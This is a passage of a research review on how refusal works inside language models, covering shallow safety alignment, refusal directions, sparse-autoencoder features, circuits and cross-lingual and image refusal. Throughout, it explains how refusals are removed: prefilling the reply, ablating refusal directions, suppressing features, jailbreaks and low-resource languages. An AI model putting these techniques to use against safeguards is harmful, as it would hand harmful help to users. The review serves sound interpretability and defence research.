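Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explained the same brittleness through the model's output. According to *ShallowDefend* (2026), they found that a chat model and its base model, given the same prompt and partial reply, differ in their next-token probabilities almost exclusively over the first few tokens of the reply. If an attacker supplies those tokens, the chat model continues much as its base model would.

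Most of the gradient in refusal training comes from the start of the reply. Suppose a base model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 after a harmful prompt, but gives "that" a probability of 0.9 after "I cannot help with", because such sentences are common in pretraining data. The losses are 3.9 and 0.1. The gradient W(p − e_r) is close to zero when the model already gives the right token a high probability, so "that" contributes much less to the update than "I".

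*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a theorem for SFT and DPO that once the first update leaves the probabilities late in a reply close to the base model's, later updates there stay small. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) explains shallow refusals differently, arguing that early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive gradients from many terms of the loss. That would apply to training on any kind of text, so it cannot by itself explain why refusals in particular are shallow.

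Qi and colleagues also proposed a loss that limits how far chosen tokens can move. Let d be the log of how much likelier a token has become compared with its probability in the original chat model. The strength of the training push on that token is then

2σ(−βd),

where σ is the same function as in the KTO loss. The push starts at 1, as in ordinary SFT, and fades as the token becomes likelier. With β = 2, a token that has doubled in probability receives 40% of the original push. A developer can set a larger β for the tokens that most need protection, which made models more robust to later fine-tuning attacks.

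Shallow training and low-dimensional refusal can occur separately. A model could differ from its base only at the first token and still use many directions to choose that token. Coalson and Hong's fail-closed Llama 3 8B comes close to this case, since it withstood ablation of its known refusal directions but usually complied when an attacker wrote the start of its reply. More varied openings might also raise the stable rank without making refusals deeper.

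Deeper alignment can also move the weak point instead of removing it. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to write an assessment of the request, then a decision, then the reply. The differences between the aligned model and an unaligned counterpart then spread over the assessment, peak near the decision token, and fade afterwards. The paper argues that this removes the single point of attack at the start of the reply. But overwriting the decision still made replies safer or less safe, so an attacker who can edit the model's text may be able to target the decision instead.

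### Reducing dimensions as a defence

Two proposals aim to leave an attacker with no single vector that controls refusal. Labunets's results suggest spreading refusal over more directions. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, propose giving the whole model fewer directions to work with. They expect refusal in this narrower space to lose its clean direction and spread over several of the remaining ones.

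They start from the premise that wide models represent abstract concepts more linearly. They trained probes to tell positive from negative emotion, and the probes were clearly more accurate in models with more than about 2,000 dimensions. But wider models are usually also larger and more capable, so width may not be the cause. The threshold cannot be strict for refusal, since Wollschläger and colleagues found working refusal directions in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has only 1,536 dimensions.

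The theoretical argument uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels. For linear classifiers whose weights have length at most L, applied to N normally distributed points in D dimensions, this complexity is at most a constant times L√(D/N), so halving D reduces the bound by a factor of about 1.4. Reducing D limits how well linear classifiers can fit noise, but a real concept may remain on one axis, and a linear classifier would still detect it there.

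Teo and colleagues tested two designs. One projects the queries and keys of a single attention head in each layer into fewer dimensions. The projection approximately preserves their dot products, which determine how strongly the head attends to each earlier token. The other design, called Bottleneck, compresses the residual stream to half its width after the first layer and then expands it again. Both designs need fine-tuning, so they also fine-tuned unmodified models as controls.

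The table shows how often each model still refused harmful requests while the researchers steered it away from refusal. Without steering, the original models refused at least 92% of these requests.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned control → head projection | Fine-tuned control → Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3% | 66% → 94% | 55% → 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 41% | 37% → 90% | 0% → 82% |
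| Qwen2 7B | 11% | 14% → 89% | 8% → 23% |

Five of the six defences worked well, and Bottleneck on Qwen2 was the exception. Protection was weaker against the opposite attack, which steers the model towards refusal. Under this attack, the original Llama 2 refused every harmless request, while the version with the head projection refused 63% and the version with Bottleneck refused 30%.

The head projection also did lasting damage. The Llama 2 version performed very poorly on arithmetic word problems, dialogue summaries and database queries, while the Bottleneck version performed similarly to the original model.

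Lower dimension probably does not explain these gains. The head projection leaves the residual stream at full width, and every layer after the bottleneck can again write to all of the stream's dimensions, so neither design confines the activations that a steering attack edits in the middle layers. Teo and colleagues show that harmful and harmless prompts no longer form separate clusters in Llama 2 when plotted along the two directions of greatest variation. But refusal could still follow a direction outside that plot, and fine-tuning around an unfamiliar component may have disrupted the old direction for reasons unrelated to the number of dimensions.

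## Explanations by features, attention heads and circuits

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the single-direction account does not explain how a model computes the direction from a request or how later layers turn it into a refusal. Researchers have tried to explain these steps by dividing the model into smaller parts. Some break activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, some measure what each attention head or MLP contributes, and some trace circuits of connections between these components.

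### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, which Joad and colleagues used to find shared refusal features, rebuilds activations from a learned dictionary of directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature activations a₁, a₂, and so on, most of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies each by its direction and adds up the results:

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b + ε

Here b is a constant and ε is the error, the part of x that the dictionary misses. Training reduces the error while keeping the number of active features small.

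Suppose a dictionary for two-dimensional activations contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reconstruct the activation (3, 4) from the first two directions, with feature activations of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with a feature activation of 5. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second is sparser, so training for sparsity favours it. The dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, which lets it represent features that overlap in superposition.

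To intervene on a feature, researchers change its activation from a to a′ and keep everything else, including the error:

x′ = x + (a′ − a)d

Changing a feature moves the activation along a direction, as steering does, but the two methods differ in how researchers find the direction and how far they move the activation. Researchers find a refusal direction by comparing two sets of prompts, while an autoencoder learns its dictionary of feature directions without labels. Directional ablation removes whatever component the activation has along the refusal direction r. Switching off a feature has no effect on prompts where the encoder already gives it a value of zero.

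The features in the dictionary have no labels, so on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, a language model writes a short description of each one from the texts that activate it most.

### Harm features and refusal features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for refusal features in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they took the ten features whose directions were closest to the model's refusal direction. From all layers combined, they then kept the twenty with the largest estimated effect on the first word of the reply. Setting these features to negative values made both models answer harmful requests. Features chosen only for their closeness to the refusal direction had little effect in Gemma, and features chosen only for their effect on the first word generally did poorly.

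To separate harm features from refusal features, Yeo and colleagues repeated the search on seven categories of harmful request. They labelled the features that appeared in every category (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) as refusal features and the others as harm features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activation of the refusal features at the template tokens by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while suppressing random sets of features a hundred times larger reduced it by 5% and 19%. They conclude that harm features activate refusal features. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the template.

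Suppressing the harm features meant multiplying their activations by −3, which is a stronger intervention than turning them off. An activation of 2 became −6, so the residual stream moved four times as far along the feature's direction as it would have if the activation had been set to 0. The search had also started from features close to the refusal direction, so pushing them to negative values moved the residual stream directly against refusal. Some of the drop in the refusal features may have come from this overlap. The random features don't control for it, because most of them aren't close to the refusal direction. A better control would use features that are equally close to the refusal direction but unrelated to harm.

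The same features help describe jailbreaks. Yeo and colleagues compared jailbreak prompts with plainly worded versions of the same requests, which the models refused. The refusal features were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama on successful jailbreaks, compared with 18% and 10% on failed ones. The harm features were also 49% less active on Gemma's successful jailbreaks, but only 10% less active on Llama's, so the representation of harm seems to survive better in Llama.

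A test of probes supports the same conclusion. Yeo and colleagues trained one probe on the refusal features and another on the whole activation, using plain harmful and harmless prompts. They then tested both on successful jailbreak prompts, counting "harmless" as the correct answer because the model had not refused. By this standard, the feature probe was right on 66% of Llama's jailbreaks and the whole-activation probe on only 3%. For catching jailbreaks, the whole-activation probe did better, since it labelled 97% of these harmful prompts as harmful, although the figures don't show how many harmless prompts in the same style it would flag.

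### Features that come on when others go off

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) looked for larger sets of features in the same two models. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they started with features close to the refusal direction and discarded those with little effect on the probability of "I" as the first word. This left 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Removing the selected features made the attack succeed on 70% of the prompts in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Removing equal numbers of random active features worked on none of the prompts in Llama and five prompts in Gemma.

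Many of the features that the search had selected were not active on the prompts. Removing an inactive feature should change nothing, but when the researchers removed only the active ones, the number of successes fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Prakash and colleagues infer that some features are backups that stay dormant until the ablation removes others. They call this the hydra effect, a name from earlier work on networks that compensate for damage.

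A small example shows why backup components matter for every method in this field. Suppose a model refuses if either feature A or feature B is active, and A normally keeps B at zero. Removing A turns B on, so the model still refuses. Removing B alone has no effect because B was already off. A researcher who tests one feature at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though the model stops refusing when both are removed.

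Llama's backups may be a side effect of editing an unusual token rather than a second way of recognising harm. About 74% of them became active on special tokens that the template supplies, and nearly all of those did so on the marker that opens every text. Tokens in these models cannot attend to later tokens, so without an intervention the activation at that marker is the same for every prompt and cannot carry information about the request. Yeo and colleagues excluded the marker from their own study because its activations are abnormally large.

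In Gemma, the backup features were active on a wider range of tokens. Raising their values on the opening marker also affected responses to harmless requests. The model called meditation "a serious and potentially harmful practice", and at higher values it refused to discuss meditation at all. These features can influence refusal, whether or not they do so in ordinary use.

Prakash and colleagues then searched for features that interact. They trained a factorization machine, a classifier that gives a weight to every feature and to every pair of features:

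score = w₀ + Σ wᵢaᵢ + Σ (vᵢ·vⱼ) aᵢaⱼ

The first sum runs over features and the second over pairs of features. Each feature has a short learned vector v, and the dot product of two features' vectors is the weight of their interaction. The researchers added features whose vectors resembled those of the features they had already found. Ablating the enlarged set worked on 57% of the prompts in Llama, whereas ablating features from an ordinary linear probe worked on only 12% (101 prompts).

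They take this as evidence that refusal features interact nonlinearly. But the search with the factorization machine started from features already known to affect refusal, while the search with the linear probe used only the probe's weights. This difference may explain the gap. Both classifiers also learned to distinguish AdvBench prompts from Alpaca prompts, which differ in style as well as harmfulness.

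The feature descriptions are another weakness. Most of the features that affected refusal had descriptions about programming or punctuation. Three annotators read the descriptions and example texts for a sample of Llama's features and chose the categories of harm that each feature represented. Only 13% of their majority choices matched the categories on which the feature was active. The dictionary is also partly arbitrary. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders with different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

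Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) also traced features behind refusal. According to Prakash and colleagues, it examined a single jailbreak prompt and did not reach a definitive explanation.

### From patching to edge attribution

A list of features doesn't show how one part of a network passes information to another. To trace this, researchers extend activation patching, which Nguyen and colleagues used to compare training methods. Patching copies one component's output from a corrupted run, such as one on a harmless request, into a clean run on a harmful request. The component's effect is the resulting change in a chosen measure m, such as the log-odds of refusal.

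Researchers can also patch a single connection, called an edge, between a component that writes to the residual stream and a later one that reads from it. For example, the input to an MLP in layer 10 is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote to the stream, so researchers can replace one term of that sum for this MLP alone. Qwen2.5 7B has 260,956 edges before the middle of the network, and patching them one by one would take that many runs per prompt.

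Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient of m:

effect ≈ (a_corrupt − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a

The estimate fails when m has levelled off. Suppose m equals a up to a maximum of 1, and a is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching reduces m from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the gradient at a = 4 is 0, so the estimated effect is also 0.

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two runs. If the five points are 0.4, 1.2, 2.0, 2.8 and 3.6, the gradient is 1 at the first and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2. The estimate is then −0.8, which is much closer to the true effect.

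After ranking the edges, researchers test a circuit C by running the model with clean values on its edges and corrupted values elsewhere, and then the other way round. The first run gives the circuit's faithfulness and the second its necessity:

faithfulness = (m(only C clean) − m(corrupt)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupt))

necessity = (m(clean) − m(C corrupted)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupt))

A perfect circuit scores 100% on both. Its edges are enough to restore the behaviour, and corrupting them removes it.

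### Circuits before and after the refusal direction

In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) divided Qwen2.5 7B in two at layer 15, using a refusal direction found there by Arditi and colleagues' method. A circuit before this layer rebuilds the activation's component along the direction, and a circuit after it carries the effect of changing that component into the reply. The corrupted run for the first circuit uses the same harmful prompt, with the refusal direction removed at every layer.

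A connected circuit of 699 edges, or 0.27% of the candidates, rebuilt the component with 98.8% faithfulness and 93.9% necessity on 64 new prompts. The researchers tested behaviour with a different set, the 3,000 highest-ranked edges, which need not form complete paths. The model refused 93.8% of harmful requests normally and 20.3% with these edges ablated. When only these edges kept their clean values, it refused 95.3%.

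They then ablated the 3,000 edges and restored only each prompt token's component along the refusal direction at layer 15. The table gives the average log-odds of a refusal at the end of the prompt.

| Condition | Refusal log-odds |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 4.94 |
| Random edges ablated (three sets) | 4.55 to 4.70 |
| Selected edges ablated | −9.73 |
| Selected edges ablated, refusal component restored | 4.10 |
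| Selected edges ablated, whole layer-15 activation restored | 4.94 |

Ablation lowered the log-odds by 14.68, and restoring the one number per token brought back 13.83 of that, or 94.2%. The result in the last row is guaranteed, because the later layers then receive exactly their normal input.

The experiment's design favours a high recovery. The researchers chose the ablated edges for their effect on the component along the refusal direction and replaced their values with those from a run without that direction, so the damage was mainly to that component. Restoring that component could still have failed if later layers had needed something else that the ablation disturbed. Its success shows that little else the ablation disturbed mattered for the first word.

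Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu similarly say that the result holds for this particular intervention and doesn't imply that refusal in ordinary use is one-dimensional. Marshall and colleagues found that equalising the component in Llama 3 8B did not equalise the refusal rates, which also suggests that other parts of the activation matter.

The researchers steered the model away from refusal and looked for the edges in the second half of the network that carried the effect. Steering cut refusals from 98.4% to 3.1%. When steering could act only through a circuit of 8,000 edges, about 4% of those available, refusals still fell to 9.4%. Blocking this circuit brought refusals back to 98.4%, while blocking a random circuit of the same size left steering effective.

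Knowing the direction also made it easier to find a circuit for the whole path from request to reply, because it gave the researchers a good place to split the network in two. They joined the 699 edges to 10,000 later ones and compared the result with an equally large set from a direct search. With only the joined circuit intact, the model refused 90.6% of harmful requests, compared with 51.6% for the direct set. A connected circuit from the direct search needed about twice as many edges to reach similar faithfulness.

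### A steering circuit need not be the model's own

Steering may produce a behaviour through connections that the model doesn't normally use for it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found signs of this for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They gave Qwen paired instructions to be sycophantic or not, and computed a sycophancy direction from its replies.

A circuit of only 2,998 edges carried nearly all the effect of steering along this direction. Steering reduced average sycophancy, as scored by a judge model, from 80.2 to 38.7, and steering through the circuit alone reduced it to 39.4. Circuits for the effect of the instructions themselves were far larger, and the best circuit from instruction to reply had a faithfulness of only 77% even with 99,979 edges.

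The direction also accounted for only part of the instructions' effect. The researchers replaced parts of the activations in a sycophantic run with the corresponding parts from the paired non-sycophantic run. Replacing the component along the direction removed 30% of the shift in the model's preference between stored sycophantic and normal answers. Replacing everything except that component removed 49%, and replacing the whole activation removed 81%.

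This 30% is not directly comparable with the 94% for refusal because the two numbers come from different tests. The sycophancy test used activations from two ordinary instructions, which can differ in many ways, while the refusal test used the difference produced by artificially removing one direction. A fairer comparison would take matched harmful and harmless requests, swap only the refusal component between them, and measure how much of the difference in refusal the swap removes. Until someone runs that test on Qwen, the study's evidence that refusal has a compact circuit under this kind of ablation is stronger than its evidence that refusal is simpler than sycophancy.

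The study covers one model, and its attribution method returns one high-scoring circuit even though others might also work. The number of edges in a circuit also depends on where the circuit starts and ends and on what it is meant to reproduce.

### Attention heads or MLPs

Studies have traced refusal to different parts of the network. Yin and colleagues stopped most refusals in two Llama models by suppressing about 20 early attention heads, while Nguyen and colleagues found that MLPs played the largest role in many of the models they trained.

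Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, measured how much each attention and MLP step contributes to the refusal direction. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the direction r is a sum of contributions from the components before it. The share of component c is

share = (r_c · r) / |r|²

where r_c is the difference between that component's average output on harmful and on harmless prompts. Suppose r is (2, 0), an attention step contributes (1.2, 0.5), and two MLPs contribute (0.5, −0.5) and (0.3, 0). Their shares are 60%, 25% and 15%.

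In all four models studied, attention steps had the largest individual shares, while the MLPs had smaller shares spread over more layers. However, a share describes an average difference and may not reliably predict what a component does under intervention. For example, two MLPs in Qwen3 4B had negative shares, meaning they wrote against the refusal direction, but leaving either one out of the ablation made the ablation about ten percentage points less effective.

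Siu and colleagues therefore also ran a causal test. They removed the refusal direction from the outputs of some components and left the others alone. Between 28% and 48% of the components before the chosen layer were enough to reproduce 88% to 101% of the effect of removing it from the whole residual stream. MLPs outnumbered attention steps in every set:

| Model | Attention steps | MLPs | Share of earlier components | Share of full effect |
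|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 8 | 48% | 88% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 7 | 28% | 91% |
| Phi-4-mini | 2 | 9 | 38% | 97% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 2 | 8 | 29% | 101% |

Both sides of the dispute can find support in one study, because attention makes the largest individual contributions but ablation requires more MLPs than attention steps.

Their further claim, that refusal is concentrated in about half of the residual stream's coordinates, is less convincing. In these models, 51% to 54% of the coordinates account for 95% of the refusal direction's squared length. For a vector of random, normally distributed numbers, the figure would be about 55%, so the refusal direction is hardly more concentrated than a random one. The control experiment doesn't support the claim either. The researchers rotated the direction at random and found that ablating it then had almost no effect, but this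 rotation produces a random direction, and ablating a random direction does little whichever coordinates are largest.

The evidence that MLPs matter more than attention is weaker than it may look. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, used EAP-IG to rank MLP output channels in Llama and Gemma models, but they didn't rank attention heads. Their results can show which MLP channels matter most, but they don't compare MLPs with attention.

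Within the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B, the top fifth of channels lay mostly in layers 1 to 6 and in the last layer. Across five categories of harm, any two sets shared on average 57% of the channels that appeared in either, compared with about 11% for random sets of that size. This overlap agrees with Joad and colleagues' finding that refusal topics share a core of features.

Kasliwal and colleagues tested the ranking by training models to refuse more often while changing only the selected channels. For requests about crime, this raised Llama's refusal rate from 42.2% to 83.6%, and the model refused 2.6% of harmless requests. Training without this restriction gave a similar refusal rate for harmful requests (86.0%), but the model refused 15.4% of harmless ones.

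A stricter control changed the lowest-ranked channels instead of the selected ones. In Llama, changing the selected channels produced about 20 percentage points more refusals on average than changing the lowest-ranked ones. In Gemma 3 4B, the lowest-ranked channels did almost as well as the selected ones in several categories (87.0% against 91.0% for hate, and 70.6% against 74.2% for sexual content). Training can apparently install refusal in channels that weren't important for it before, so a successful edit is limited evidence about where refusal was originally.

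### Whether the methods measure the same thing

The two studies also compared different pairs of runs. Siu and colleagues compared harmful with harmless requests, and looked only at components before the layer where they measured the direction. Kasliwal and colleagues used the same harmful request in both runs, followed by the opening of either a refusal or a compliant reply. Their ranking reflects how the model continues a given opening, which may involve little of the process that recognises harm. Attention could therefore contribute most to bringing information about harm to the end of the prompt, while MLPs contribute more to turning the resulting signal into words. This would reconcile the findings, but neither study tests it.

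Results can also depend on the attribution method. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, compared several methods on tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The weaker gradient-based methods gave different results from the stronger ones for MLPs, but not for attention heads. If this carries over to refusal, claims about MLPs need more checking than claims about attention.

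Arora and colleagues' method learns a single ranking of components that works for circuits of many sizes, instead of finding a separate circuit for each size. They also applied it to weights, to find which differences between a base model and its chat version account for refusal. Restoring 2% of the chat model's weights to their base values in Llama 3.2 1B, and 1% in Llama 3.1 8B, was enough to remove most refusals. General abilities changed little. The larger model's score on arithmetic word problems fell from 81.0% to 79.5%.

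This result concerns the origin of refusal more directly than most feature and circuit studies do, because it identifies changes made after pretraining. The restored weights may be the few links that connect refusal to a much larger computation, which may already exist in the base model, so refusal doesn't necessarily occupy 1% of the model. A small share of weights can also be spread across the whole network, so the smaller percentage in the 8B model doesn't show that refusal lies in fewer layers or heads there.

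Yeo and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the activations of base models, yet the features they found controlled refusal in chat models. Safety training may therefore have connected refusal to directions that the base model already used for something else. Du and colleagues found that a base model's own refusal direction barely affects its trained versions. That is compatible with this explanation, because the individual features could persist while training changed how they combine.

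To settle the dispute over components, researchers would need to apply the same intervention and the same measure of refusal to all attention heads and MLPs in one model. They would also need to ablate components in groups, since backup components can hide the effect of removing any single one. The table compares the accounts on four questions.

| Explanation | What it identifies | How researchers test it | What it predicts | Where it fails |
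|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction or cone | A line or region in activation space that controls refusal | Ablate the component along it, or add to it | Ablation stops refusals of new harmful requests, and steering causes refusals of harmless ones | Leaves out how the model computes the direction and turns it into words |
| Sparse features | Many narrower directions, each active on few inputs | Set their activations to zero or to negative values | Suppressing harm features weakens refusal features at later tokens | Descriptions are unreliable, dictionaries vary between training runs, and dormant features can take over |
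| Attention heads and MLPs | The components that write or use the refusal signal | Patch their outputs, or remove the refusal direction from them | Intervening on a minority of components works nearly as well as intervening on all | Rankings depend on the pair of runs and the attribution method |
| Circuit | The connections that carry the signal from request to reply | Keep only these connections, or ablate them | The circuit alone preserves refusal, and the model without it complies | Depends on the corrupted run, and other circuits may work as well |
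| Changed weights | The differences from the base model that refusal depends on | Restore them to their base values | Refusals disappear while general abilities remain | Leaves out what the weights compute |

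## Other languages, images and reasoning models

Nearly all the results so far come from short English requests to models that answer immediately. Developers also deploy these models in other languages and with image input, and many newer open models write out long reasoning before they answer. A refusal direction found on English text may not explain refusal in these settings.

### One direction across fourteen languages

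In *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Xinpeng Wang, Mingyang Wang and colleagues machine-translated Arditi and colleagues' prompts into thirteen languages, including German, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba. They call a language safety-aligned if a model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. Yoruba is clearly not safety-aligned in this sense, since Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of 572 harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English, 3.5% in German and 29.2% in Korean.

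The researchers computed a refusal direction from English prompts and ablated it in models from four families. Compliance rose substantially in all the safety-aligned languages. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked about as well, bringing compliance in three models close to 90% or higher. Even in Yoruba, ablating the English direction raised Gemma 2 9B's compliance from 57% to 87%, and adding it lowered compliance to 28%.

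Wang and colleagues explain the transfer by showing that the directions from different languages are nearly parallel. Their method makes this more likely, because each direction is the difference between the harmful and harmless averages in one language, which removes anything that all prompts in that language share. In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmful prompts average (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). If Thai text adds (0, 5) to every activation, the averages become (3, 6) and (1, 6), but their difference is still (2, 0). The prompts are also translations of one another, so any difference in topic between the harmful and harmless sets carries over to every language. That could make the directions look more alike than they should, but it would not explain why ablating them stops refusals.

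If the direction is the same, something else must explain why models comply more often in some languages. Wang and colleagues point to weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. They measure it with the silhouette score, which for one prompt is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to prompts in its own group and b its average distance to the other group. A score near 1 means well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means overlapping ones. In Llama, English scored 0.50, while German, Chinese and Thai scored between 0.22 and 0.24. But Yoruba scored 0.32, which is higher than German, although Llama complied with far more harmful requests in Yoruba. Like the cluster distances in studies of alignment training, this score is a poor guide to refusal.

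The researchers got better evidence by intervening on the model's activations. They subtracted the average activation for harmful prompts the model had refused from the average for harmful prompts it had answered. Adding the resulting vector made the model answer 20% to 70% of the prompts it had refused, and subtracting it made the model refuse nearly all the harmful prompts it had answered. The difference in activations between the two groups therefore affects whether the model refuses.

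### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova (2026) writes that only one of those fourteen languages, Yoruba, clearly lacks the data and tools that language technology needs. Her October study, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeats the experiments on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Farsi). The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests in each language after she ablated a direction computed from one of them.

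| Direction ablated | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The high numbers for Bashkir and Tajik requests are misleading, because the model complied with most of them before any ablation. Ivanova therefore measures how much of the remaining room each ablation used up:

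Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

For the English direction and Bashkir requests, this is (0.977 − 0.879) / 0.121, or about 0.81. For the Bashkir direction and the same requests, it is −1.30, meaning the model refused more often after the ablation.

Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably affect refusal in any language she tested. This conclusion fits the Bashkir direction better than the Tajik one, because ablating the Tajik direction nearly tripled compliance with Belarusian requests (Δ = 0.63) and raised compliance with English requests from 4.9% to 33.2%.

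The geometry partly matches these results. At layer 30, where the English direction comes from, the Belarusian direction is closely aligned with it, while the Bashkir direction is almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about −0.01. However, the Bashkir direction is most similar to the English one at about layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at about layers 20 to 25.

### Mechanism, training or layer

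The Bashkir result probably arises because a harmful request in Bashkir seldom moves the activation far enough along the English direction. A different refusal mechanism in Bashkir is less likely, because adding the English direction lowered compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, and ablating it removed most of the few refusals in each language. The later layers therefore respond to the same direction in all these languages, though less strongly in some.

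A poorly chosen layer could still explain why the Bashkir direction has so little effect. Ivanova's transfer results apply to the standard extraction layer. Ablating a direction taken from layers 35 to 40 would show whether the later signal also controls refusal.

The method may also fail when the model rarely refuses. If a model complies with 88% of harmful requests, the average for harmful prompts comes mostly from prompts that the model is about to answer. Subtracting the harmless average may then give a vector that represents the topic of the requests and very little of refusal. Wang and colleagues discard harmful prompts on which the model's first word is unlikely to be a refusal, but few Bashkir prompts would pass that filter.

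The use of machine translation also makes the results less certain. Ivanova checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and she is least confident about Bashkir. Her compliance rate includes every reply that a classifier doesn't label as a refusal, so a confused answer to a garbled request would count as compliance.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, July 2026) examines whether a model still represents harm when it fails to refuse. Its benchmark covers 18 languages in four tiers, from the most training data to the least. Each of the 385 harmful prompts has a harmless counterpart with the same structure and length, a tighter control than comparing AdvBench with Alpaca. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model. Llama's average compliance with plainly translated prompts rose from about 8% in the top tier to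 over 70% in the bottom two.

In the top three tiers, linear probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of at least 0.85, even in languages where the models often complied with harmful prompts. Ifebi and colleagues call this subthreshold activation, because the model represents the harm but the activation doesn't reach far enough along the refusal direction to trigger refusal. In the bottom tier, the representation of harm itself deteriorated, and for Yoruba and Zulu the probes came close to chance in late layers.

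This distinction between representing harm and refusing follows Zhao and colleagues' work on English prompts. The claim that representing harm fails to trigger refusal in the third tier needs evidence from an intervention. The steering results in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik supply some, because adding the missing component restored many refusals.

Ifebi and colleagues also compared their probes' directions across languages. The angles between the English harm subspace and those of other languages ranged from 40–65° in the top tier to 85–90° in the bottom tier. These angles are hard to interpret, because refusal directions transfer almost perfectly between several top-tier languages, and because two probes dominated by noise would also be nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

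They then fitted a five-dimensional refusal cone to English activations and found that only its first direction separated harmful from harmless prompts across languages. In Qwen, the gap between the two groups along this direction was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in the other languages, while the other four directions had gaps near or below zero. The researchers conclude that refusal is effectively one-dimensional across languages. However, they started the search from the English difference-in-means vector and fitted the cone to stored activations. They did not check that each direction controls refusal, so their result only shows which directions separate prompts, whereas Wollschläger and colleagues tested their cones by ablation.

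Weaker safety training in these languages is still the most natural explanation for the middle tiers, but none of the three studies varied the training. A direct test would be to train a model to refuse in Bashkir, then recompute the Bashkir direction and see whether it has moved closer to the English one. In the bottom tier, safety training may not be the main problem, because a model that barely understands a request can't easily detect harm in it.

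### Images and the wrong zero point

A model that accepts images uses a vision network to turn each image into a series of vectors. A projection module maps these into the same space as the token vectors, and the language model processes them together with the text. Such models usually inherit their refusals from the language model and receive little additional safety training on images.

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether a direction computed from text alone also works on images. They asked three models to caption safe and unsafe images while strengthening whatever component each activation already had along the text direction:

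x′ = x + α(r̂·x)r̂

Setting α = 1 doubles the component. In most layers, the models then refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the text direction carries some information about images. But steering at layer 10 of Gemma 3 4B made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe images as well.

This happened because safe and unsafe images both had large components along the refusal direction. Suppose every image adds 6 to this component, safe content subtracts 1, and unsafe content adds 1. The components are then 5 and 7, and doubling them gives 10 and 14, which could both be large enough to cause a refusal. Subtracting the shared 6 first leaves −1 and 1, so the sign separates the two images.

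D'Incà and colleagues estimated the shared part by averaging the activations of randomly coloured images, which the model processes as images but which depict nothing. They subtracted this average and steered only when the remaining component was positive. They also limited each push to the distance from the activation to the nearer of the two text averages. The table gives refusal rates for safe images first and unsafe images second.

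| Model | No steering | Steering with subtraction | Steering without subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% / 18.2% | 1.3% / 43.3% | 4.0% / 26.4% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% / 0.2% | 7.3% / 68.1% | 99.2% / 97.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5% / 11.2% | 10.3% / 70.4% | 63.9% / 72.8% |

Without the subtraction, Molmo2 refused nearly everything. Marshall and colleagues described a similar problem in text models, where a component of zero doesn't always mean no refusal. A language-wide offset cancels when researchers compute a direction within that language. In Molmo2's case, the direction comes from text but the activations come from images, so the offset remains.

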